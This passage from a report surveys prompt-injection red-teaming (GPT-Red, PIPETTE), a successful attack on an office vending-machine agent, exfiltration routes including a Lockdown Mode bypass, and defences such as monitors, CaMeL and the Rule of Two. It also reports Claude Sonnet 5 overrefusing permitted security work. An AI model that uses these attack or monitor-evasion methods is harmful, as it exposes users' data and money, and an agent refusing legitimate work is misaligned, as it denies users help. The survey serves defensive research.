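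*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, points out that no single grader can recognise every successful injection, because an injection can aim at almost anything the user doesn't want. Specifying success separately for each setting deals with this problem.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's contest on indirect injection, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The gap may owe as much to the number of attempts as to skill, since a program can make far more attempts than a person. But skill does seem to matter, because GPT-Red also outperformed a GPT-5.5 that was only prompted to act as an attacker. In ten scenarios involving data theft from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded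 in more of them and used fewer tokens.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a working product, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got an expensive item repriced at $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because a model this good at attacking would be useful to criminals.

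OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. The results look impressive:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000.
- On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier.
- One class of direct injection, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, had worked on GPT-5.1 up to 95% of the time or more. It now works less than 10% of the time.

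All three figures are for direct injection. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports only that its latest model scores more than 97% on several of its own tests, which have become too easy to be informative. The first figure also measures resistance to GPT-Red, which supplied the training material, so the model had already trained on its kinds of attack, though the test settings were new.

A test by Anthropic, a competitor, suggests that the latest gains may not extend far beyond those habits. Using indirect injections collected in a Gray Swan contest, Anthropic found that an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 against a precursor of GPT-Red, so this comparison covers only the most recent step in the programme.

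### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has said much less about its training. In its clearest statement, published with Claude Opus 4.5, it said it uses reinforcement learning, putting injections into simulated web pages and rewarding Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent. An internal attacker with 100 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without outside safeguards, compared with 13.8% against the earlier Sonnet 4.5.

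This account doesn't mention a reward for completing the user's task, unlike He and colleagues' formula and OpenAI's description of GPT-Red, though Anthropic may well include one. Without one, Claude could do well in training by being suspicious of everything.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, long reports on the testing of each new model, give results on prompt injection but don't explain the training behind them. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that professional attackers had a success rate of 0.93% against it as a browser agent, down from 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6, in scenarios that were not in either model's training. Something in the training evidently worked very well, but other vendors can't learn from the card what it was. The card also reports that some Anthropic staff found Sonnet 5 too quick to suspect an injection.

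Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to disagree about whether people are better than automated systems at finding attacks. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios, which is strong evidence against any general human advantage, although that figure doesn't measure how original the attacks were. OpenAI still plans to use human testers alongside GPT-Red.

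### A better attacker, a weaker defence

Vendors judge automated attackers largely by how often they succeed. This makes sense for showing that a model is vulnerable, but for collecting training material, a tool that finds ten different weaknesses once each may be more useful than one that finds the same weakness a thousand times.

*PIPETTE* tested this by comparing two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn by reinforcement learning. Each tool attacked two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The researchers then retrained fresh copies of the models on each tool's successful attacks.

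PISmith looked like the better tool. On Qwen3-4B it succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama the success rates were closer, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, ten from each of its four simulated workplaces. They chose pairs on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B, so the results measure performance on hard cases, not the general failure rate. They ran a fixed set of attacks and two adaptive searches against each model. The searches could make about 250 attempts at each pair and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives the highest of the three success rates.

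| Model and retraining method | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four settings, the tool that had broken more training tasks produced the more vulnerable model. However, the differences are less certain than the percentages suggest. With 40 pairs, one success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the largest gap is 19 successes against 11. If we treat the two results as independent samples, two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The other gaps are only one or two successes. The three-out-of-four pattern is also weak evidence, since four tosses of a fair coin give at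 least three heads 31% of the time.

In the experiment, PISmith's additional successful attacks brought no visible benefit. It had broken twice as many training tasks on Qwen3-4B as the other tool, so a vendor choosing between them on that basis would have expected it to produce a clearly stronger model.

### Many attacks, few strategies

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had collected thousands of versions of the same few strategies. The reward would encourage this because both tools attacked a model that never changed, so repeating a successful strategy on the next task earned as much reward as finding a new one.

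In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. The designers of both tools had tried to prevent repetition by rewarding variety, but they measured variety by differences in wording. An attacker can score well on such a measure by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text, and RL-Hammer's designers reported that their attacker did this.

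To measure variety in strategy instead, the researchers had a language model read each successful attack and describe how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and searched for a small set of basic strategies, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, from which they could rebuild all the descriptions:

description ≈ *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

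The method keeps most of the weights *w* at zero, so each description combines only a few strategies. The result works like a dictionary. For each new attack, the software finds the entries that match best. A second language model then rates how completely those entries explain the attack, and the rating becomes a coverage score from 0 (unlike anything in the dictionary) to 1 (fully explained).

The researchers built dictionaries from each tool's attacks at nine points during its run and scored them on a separate collection of attacks. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its later dictionaries should have explained more of that collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two measurements.

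These results fit the diagnosis, but it is odd that the score fell, since each dictionary drew on every attack found so far and strategies already discovered should still have counted. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have crowded out rarer ones when the software built the dictionary, in which case the score partly measures that crowding. They also didn't have people check the language model's ratings, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only reason PISmith performed poorly.

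### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker earns a bonus for strategies missing from its dictionary:

bonus = *A* × (1 − coverage score)

A successful attack with a coverage score of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't collect the bonus by writing nonsense. The bonus has half the weight of the reward for success.

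Every 25 training steps, the software adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gets almost no bonus for returning to a strategy that once earned a large one.

This attacker found more failures than the others, and a wider range of them. It broke 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama, and its dictionaries reached coverage scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. After the models were retrained on its attacks, the highest attack success rates in the four settings were 20.0%, 2.5%, 10.0% and 5.0%, in the order of the table above. Each rate is lower than with either of the other tools.

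Adding up the four settings gives a rough check on how reliable these results are. Out of 160 tests, attackers succeeded 43 times against models trained on PISmith's attacks, 33 times against those trained on RL-Hammer's, and 15 times against those trained on PIPETTE's. The difference between the first two totals could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the third, even allowing for the reuse of the same 40 pairs. So the evidence that PIPETTE's attacks are better for training is stronger than the evidence that PISmith's are worse than RL-Hammer's.

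PIPETTE's advantage more plausibly comes from the variety of its attacks than from their greater number. On Qwen3-4B, it collected 8,299 successful texts, only 16% more than PISmith, but the models trained on them did far better. Differences in how the tools sampled tasks may also have contributed.

### Showing the agent where it went wrong

A second part of PIPETTE changes how the defender learns. Under the simple reward, an assistant gets zero if it forwards the contacts, and also if it ignores the planted text but stops before finishing the summary. The two mistakes need opposite corrections, but the zero doesn't distinguish them, and it applies to the whole attempt, including the steps the assistant got right.

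He and colleagues made two additions. The first trains the agent to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves something the user asked for. A tool result may supply facts for the user's goal, such as the Friday deadline, but not set a new goal.

The second gives each token its own score. During training, the vendor knows exactly which text it planted, so it can ask how probable each token would have been under two different hints:

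token score = log [ *p*(token | told to ignore the planted text) / *p*(token | told to follow it) ]

If the agent starts writing the stranger's address, the first token of the address is more probable under the hint to follow the planted text than under the other hint, so its score is negative. A token that belongs to the summary should score above zero. The agent writes its answer without either hint, and it won't have them after the vendor releases it.

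The researchers added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, training each version on the same attacks and testing it on a fixed set of new ones:

| Training | Attack success rate | User's task completed despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| Simple reward | 3.57% | 45.48% |
| With the reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% |
| With the token scores as well | 1.43% | 58.10% |

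The simple reward alone stopped most of the attacks. The reasoning checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's work, which fits the researchers' idea that these checks teach it to separate the planted text from the useful material around it. Simpler retraining made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, but the complete method did not.

### PIPETTE against attackers that adapt

The researchers then used both parts to train larger models and ran the two adaptive searches on the same 40 pairs. The table shows results from the more successful search for each model. The earlier defences are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen3.6 27B. SecOPD trains a model to act as it would have without the planted text.

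| Model | No added training | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

The results for the last two models are far too large to be chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the search succeeded on 37 of the 40 pairs before the training and on 4 afterwards, although OpenAI had already trained that model on the instruction hierarchy. The advantage over Meta-SecAlign is less certain because it is based on one success against five.

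On Qwen3.6 27B, PIPETTE's agent completed the user's task in 90.0% of these tests, and SecOPD's agent did so in 92.5%. But SecOPD's agent carried out the attacker's task on six times as many pairs as PIPETTE's did. An agent can complete both tasks in the same run.

A determined attacker would probably do better than these searches. The model writing the attacks had only four billion parameters, and it stopped after about 250 attempts. The test tasks were new, but they shared email, calendar, banking and file tools with the training tasks, and some of the attackers' aims were similar, such as sending money to a stranger's account. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the method's effect on the biggest commercial models is unknown.

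PIPETTE also runs the loop only once. Its attacker targets the original model, and the researchers never train a new attacker against the hardened one, so they could miss weaknesses that the training introduced. He and colleagues leave further rounds to later work and warn that they may be hard to run, because an attacker learns by comparing successes with failures, and a new one might succeed against the hardened model too rarely to learn. OpenAI's self-play may avoid this problem, since GPT-Red trained alongside its defenders while they were still easy to beat.

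## Fixes outside the model

None of these training methods removes every failure, so a vendor whose agent can send email or spend money needs safeguards that still work when an attack has fooled the model. The vendor can place them anywhere between the arrival of a stranger's text and the action it might cause. Some use a second model to judge the text or the reply, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Others are ordinary programs that apply a fixed rule, however persuasive the text is.

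### Marking untrusted text

Software can first intervene when it assembles the model's input. In spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, the software marks or encodes outside text so that the model can more easily tell where the text came from. For example, it might put the same unusual symbol between all the words of the caterer's email. In sandwich prompting, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes both as lighter alternatives to filtering. Neither method requires retraining the model.

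Spotlighting helps only if the model takes account of the marks, so it can't guarantee protection. It doesn't check or block anything itself. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style could outweigh its role markers, which is a reason to doubt that marks alone will stop a good imitation of a trusted source.

Additions to the prompt can still help. Google's warning, for example, stopped most of one attacker's attempts on Gemini 2.0. But Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, spotlighting and sandwich prompting were much less secure than CaMeL, a design that keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

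### Detecting injections before the model reads them

An input detector reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. The product can then discard the text or remove the suspicious part. Removal is better for a user with a task to finish. DataFilter, a separately trained model, reads the user's request together with the outside text, deletes hostile instructions and keeps what the task needs. If it worked perfectly on the caterer's email, the office manager's assistant would receive the Friday deadline without the line about desserts.

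A filter that checks only the user's messages will miss an attack in a document that the software retrieves later. Detectors can also miss attacks whose wording is new. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which trained classifiers caught known attacks better than hand-written rules did, but were much less accurate on unfamiliar variations.

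Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers of defense around a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The first screens the user's message with a list of known patterns and a trained classifier. The second labels each part of the input by its source and ranks retrieved documents below the business's instructions. The third checks the reply against policy rules and for signs that it has drifted off topic. If the first layer flags a message as suspicious, it passes a warning to the third.

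They tested this on 5,080 harmless and hostile samples with three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The combined layers cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with some false alarms, while the best single layer they compared it with left the rate at 38.6%. Attackers who could study the filters and revise their text would presumably succeed more often than 11.3% of the time.

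A more basic problem with detectors, as OpenAI argued in March 2026, is that detecting a well-made injection is as hard as detecting a lie. To recognise the 2025 staffing email as an attack, a detector would have needed to know whether the meeting mentioned in the email had taken place, and whether the company really used the system that was supposed to receive the employee's details. OpenAI concluded that vendors should design agents so that a successful deception can do only limited damage.

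### Monitoring what the model produces

An output monitor checks a reply or proposed action and can block it. Checking the output has an advantage over checking the input, because an attempt to email the contact list to a stranger looks much the same whatever text prompted it. However, the monitor can't keep the planted text from reaching the model, and it may miss a well-written but wrong summary.

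Guo and colleagues tested a monitor as one of five safeguards around GPT-5-Mini and around GPT-5-Mini-R, the version they had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy:

- **Sandwich:** the software repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one.
- **Reminder:** the system message explains the instruction hierarchy.
- **Output monitor:** a second copy of the model reads the whole conversation and rates from 1 to 5 how well the reply follows the hierarchy.
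- **Output rewriter:** a second copy rewrites the reply to follow the hierarchy better.
- **Best of four:** the model writes four replies, and a second copy chooses among them.

The researchers compared average robustness with average ability for each combination, measuring ability with science and mathematics questions and two tests of ordinary conversation. Most safeguards helped GPT-5-Mini. The rewriter and the sandwich, for example, made it more robust with only a slight loss of ability. On GPT-5-Mini-R, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of ability, and some safeguards made the model worse on both measures.

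Guo and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but much of it could be because GPT-5-Mini-R left fewer bad replies to repair. GPT-5-Mini behaved correctly in 84.1% of cases on average, and GPT-5-Mini-R in 94.1%. Suppose a rewriter repaired half of the bad replies and spoiled 3% of the good ones. In 1,000 cases, it would repair about 80 of GPT-5-Mini's replies and spoil 25. With GPT-5-Mini-R, it would repair about 30 and spoil 28, so almost all the benefit would be gone. A safeguard that was worth adding may therefore be worth removing after the next round of training, so a vendor has to test it again with each new model.

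Those attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, starting from a version of GPT-5 without its safety guardrails and rewarding it each time it made GPT-5-Mini-R break the hierarchy. The attacker rarely succeeded at first but gradually improved. With the output monitor in place, it improved much more slowly on all three kinds of task. A vendor that had tested only fixed attacks could have discarded a safeguard that is useful against an attacker that learns.

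### Whether a model can check itself

The monitor was a copy of the model it was checking, so one might expect the same text to fool both. The objection is easier to assess as a formula:

chance of success = chance of fooling the model × chance that the monitor then approves the result

The second factor counts only the cases in which the model has already failed. Suppose an attacker fools the model 10% of the time. If the monitor misses 20% of those failures, 2% of attacks succeed. But if the monitor is a copy of the model and misses 90% of them because the same text fools both, 9% succeed and the monitor is almost useless. A vendor can't tell which miss rate applies from the monitor's average accuracy on ordinary bad replies.

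There is good reason to worry about the second situation, because Guo and colleagues' monitor reads the entire conversation, including the attacker's message, so an attacker can write text intended for both copies. But the copies have different jobs, and a model can recognise conflicts that it handles badly, as Kariyappa and Suh found with Gemma.

The evidence so far suggests that the weaknesses overlap only partly. The monitor slowed the trained attacker, and human attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with it and 11.7% without it. But when Kariyappa and Suh had GPT-5.3 review its own drafts, the review stopped less than a third of the adaptive attacks that had succeeded.

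A vendor can try to reduce the overlap by using a different model as the monitor or by hiding the outside text from it. Google hid the text when it selected training examples for Gemini. An attacker can't use outside text to instruct a monitor that never reads it. Such a monitor could detect an email to a stranger that nobody asked for, but it couldn't check whether a summary of that text was accurate.

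### Asking the user

Before an agent does something risky, the software can show the action to the user and wait for approval. The user often knows facts that no detector can check, such as whether the staffing meeting took place. Approval only works if the request shows what will happen. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service that would also reveal to the service that the user lives in London. The user may be happy to share that, but can only decide after seeing that the link contains it.

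Confirmation is a weak protection because people stop reading the requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that frequent false alarms can train people to click through. These are judgements based on experience rather than measurements, but they are plausible. If the assistant asked the office manager about every link and reply, she would soon approve them all without looking. A few requests about unusual actions protect users better than many about routine ones, so designers need another way to decide which actions are risky.

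### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer provides training but expects some customers to lie successfully, so its software limits the size of a refund and flags suspicious messages. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 complaints and dishonest customers deceive it in 1% of them. With a limit of $50 per refund, the shop can lose at most $5,000. Better training would reduce the 1%, but the limit caps each loss at $50 even if the training is worse than the shop thought.

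Limits have to apply to particular actions, because permission to use a whole system is too broad. An agent may log in to a company's mail server with a valid password, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that the password doesn't establish which actions the user authorised. When the office manager asks for a summary of a message, her assistant has to read that message but has no reason to delete her mailbox, so the software can withhold the ability to delete during the task.

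The choice between a rule and another model's judgement also matters. Willison (2026) praised limits that are deterministic, meaning they give the same result every time, and that don't rely on an AI system's evaluation, which a sufficiently devious attack can subvert. Vendors can use source and sink analysis to decide where to put these limits. Willison thinks the easiest place is usually the routes by which data leaves, because closing them reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI has two safeguards of this kind in ChatGPT.

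### Safe Url

A web address can contain information as well as a destination. If an attacker gets an agent to open an address that includes a private detail, the site's owner can read that detail in the server's records. The agent doesn't have to send the attacker a message, and the user may not notice, because software often loads pages and images in the background.

An agent could be restricted to a list of well-known sites, but many such sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so an agent could start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. A strict list would also block much of the web. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

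1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If it is not, the software either tells the agent to find another way or shows the user a warning and lets the user decide.

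The check works because the crawler recorded its addresses earlier, without any knowledge of the user's conversation, so they are unlikely to have been built from the user's secrets. If an attacker has just made the agent build an address from the guest list for the office party, that address will almost certainly be missing from the crawler's records.

Safe Url will also stop many harmless addresses. New pages may not be in the records yet, and some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI uses Safe Url for pages the agent opens in Atlas and for searches and pages in its research agent.

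OpenAI guarantees only that, with this design, the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. An approved page can still contain false statements or an injection. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the design a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still escape. The blogger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, also warns that a safeguard protects only the features where developers use it. An earlier version, for example, was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

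### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode turns off whole features, whereas Safe Url checks one address at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for businesses, schools and healthcare organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode is optional and meant for people who handle especially sensitive information.

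In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off the research agent, agent mode and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. These restrictions apply regardless of the model's input or output.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the feature's gaps. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection, which may make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In large organisations, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and data could leak through any of them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions such as posting or editing, even in an app they trust, unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. Read-only apps are safer in this respect, although an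 attacker might still want the data they read.

Willison inferred that if some users need the feature, ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from getting data out. An earlier vulnerability gives this some support. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the security company Check Point had found a hidden way for a single malicious prompt to leak messages and uploaded files from ChatGPT. OpenAI had fixed it on 20 February, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

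Check Point later found a flaw that could have let an attacker take data from a ChatGPT chat even with Lockdown Mode on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the flaw to the preview that displays web pages inside ChatGPT's code blocks. The preview was supposed to isolate a page's contents from everything else but didn't. OpenAI fixed the preview on 18 September, and Check Point published its findings in November. OpenAI made the repair on its servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

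Retraining the model would not have fixed this flaw, because it was in ordinary software. A deterministic limit is reliable only on the routes it covers, and many ChatGPT features can make network requests. Engineers can at least find an uncovered route and close it permanently, while they have no way to permanently block persuasive wording.

### Choosing the actions before reading the text

Even when an agent's tools are limited, planted text can influence which of them it uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They propose six design patterns that meet this requirement and differ in how much freedom they leave the agent.

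| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about its own document |
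| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the outside text | Change a value that the planning model handles without seeing it |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools, and software runs it | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message after the model has turned it into a request | Influence that request, but not the final reply |

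In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under the second pattern, the assistant plans two steps: read the calendar and write an email to the boss's address. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, because the assistant chose the steps and the recipient before it read the entry. The attacker could still change what the email says, and the boss might receive a false schedule.

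Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns restrict what an agent can do. These restrictions suit some jobs better than others. In their ten case studies, they match an email and calendar assistant to three patterns, but a coding agent to only one, the dual model. A coding agent often has to read a project's files before it can know what to do next.

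### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute designs. It adds labels, called capabilities, that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a short program for an agent asked to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

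1. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. It hasn't seen any of the channel's messages, and it won't.
2. The *interpreter*, an ordinary program, runs the first step. It stores the messages under a name and labels them as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the *quarantined model*, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. It stores the answer with a label that records its origin.
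4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small program that examines the proposed action and the labels on its data and returns either "allow" or "deny". If the policy allows it, Bob gets his message.

Now suppose someone has posted text in the channel telling AI agents to forward all the channel's messages to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the post. The post may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return something in place of Bob's address. The program has no step that forwards messages, so none are forwarded.

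Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. We can write it as

plan = *f*(user's request, trusted information such as tool descriptions)

The channel's messages are not an input to *f*. If the program contains a choice, such as what to do if the channel doesn't mention Bob, the messages can affect which branch runs, but they can't add a branch that the privileged model didn't write.

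CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the data is true. If someone posts a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may extract it even if the post contains no malicious instruction. The program then runs as planned and sends the message to the wrong person. Someone has to write policies to prevent this. A policy could block messages to any address that came from a chat channel, but it would also block this harmless request when the address was correct. Another could allow the message because it contains nothing private, but block a customer file from being sent to the same address.

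A policy that runs just before an action may also reject a plan late, after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before it starts. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules such as

always (the plan sends a direct message → the recipient is trusted)

If any path breaks a rule, the software reports that path to the privileged model, which can try to write a better plan. In Bob's case, the check could reject the plan before the channel is read, and the new plan might take his address from a company directory instead.

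### How well the guarantee holds

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But its guarantee assumes a trusted request and correct policies, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for agents. The survey adds that several data transfers may together cause a leak even if the policies allow each one. Information can also escape through side channels, which are clues in how a program behaves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that can repeatedly leak up to one bit of secret information at a time.

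The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a second that searched a database and a third that sent messages. All three used CaMeL, but an instruction planted in the database still caused the messaging agent to send job applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents had treated the text as data, but the messaging agent received it as part of its instructions. The researchers then proved that, under a mild assumption, a multi-agent system of this kind can't have control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data, even when every agent has it individually.

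They solved this by giving agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data. They tested the result on a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, using five models and no security policies. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The last two rates differ little, probably because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the gap between agents. The proof and the demonstration are better reasons to close that gap than the benchmark results are.

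CaMeL also makes some legitimate work difficult. The privileged model can't read a project's README file, so it can't follow the instructions there, even when the user wants it to, unless someone first declares the file trusted. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a newer design, TACIT, that also tracks where data came from but lets the user-facing agent work step by step as usual. On AgentDojo, TACIT was about as useful as CaMeL and blocked every injection except one. In that case, the user had asked for a particular hotel, and planted text in the hotel's reviews recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

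### The Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around CaMeL can still decide which abilities to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple rule for this. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

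The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because C includes actions such as deleting a file, which can do harm without sending any data out. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check.

The office manager's assistant has all three if it reads strangers' emails (A), searches her mailbox (B) and sends replies (C). The mail company could remove A by letting it read only messages from people she trusts, but then it couldn't help with an email from a new caterer. Removing B would keep it out of the mailbox, where it is most useful. For most offices, the best choice is probably to restrict C by letting the assistant send email only to approved addresses, or only after the user has read the draft.

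An agent can also change configuration during a task. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that has read both a stranger's instructions and the company's files could leak the files if it went back online.

The rule is easy to apply, but each property requires judgement. A developer might treat a cloud provider's official tool as trustworthy input, yet Alibaba Cloud's tool returned text containing requests for information that agents had no reason to give. Meta also notes that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give its user false information, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

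Some of the most useful agents don't fit the rule. An agent that handles email overnight needs all three properties, and nobody is awake to approve its actions. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually do some of this supervision. Developers would then need to show that an email that fools the agent doesn't also fool its supervisor.

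## What a fix costs

Most people who use an agent on a given day are not under attack, but its defenses can still give them worse answers, make them wait longer or block a legitimate task because of a false alarm. The vendor pays for computing and staff time and can pass some of that expense on to its customers. Researchers have measured many of these drawbacks, though often on small models.

### Worse conversation after retraining

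After training GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, Guo and colleagues also tested the new model, GPT-5-Mini-R, on ordinary work:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model kept its ability in science and mathematics but got worse at conversation, where its win rate and preference score both fell. The win rate is how often its replies beat those from o1, an older OpenAI model, on questions typical of ChatGPT's more valuable uses. The preference score estimates how much users like a reply's style. A vendor that tested its patch only on exam questions would have missed both declines.

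Losing five more comparisons in every hundred is a small decline for any one user. But it affects everyone who uses the model, while only those who encounter an attack benefit directly from the fix. Guo and colleagues don't explain the decline, so it is only a guess that training on short tasks with rigid formats made the replies plainer.

The training tasks that penalise overrefusal prevented a much larger loss of helpfulness. Without them, average helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations was 0.613 instead of 0.773, while the average safety score was only slightly higher, at 0.974 instead of 0.957.

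These tasks seem to have prevented damage without making the model more willing to help in general. Its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on harmless requests like those in training, but fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on similar requests from Tensor Trust, a public test based on an online game.

Overrefusal is worst for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a test with 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5 helped 91.55% of the time, compared with 97.33% for its predecessor, so failures roughly tripled. Sonnet 5 also refused more malicious requests, 92.37% compared with 76.60%. The test covers what users ask for, so it doesn't show that training against planted text caused the change. However, the staff who found Sonnet 5 too quick to suspect an injection described a similar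 problem.

### Tasks lost to adversarial training

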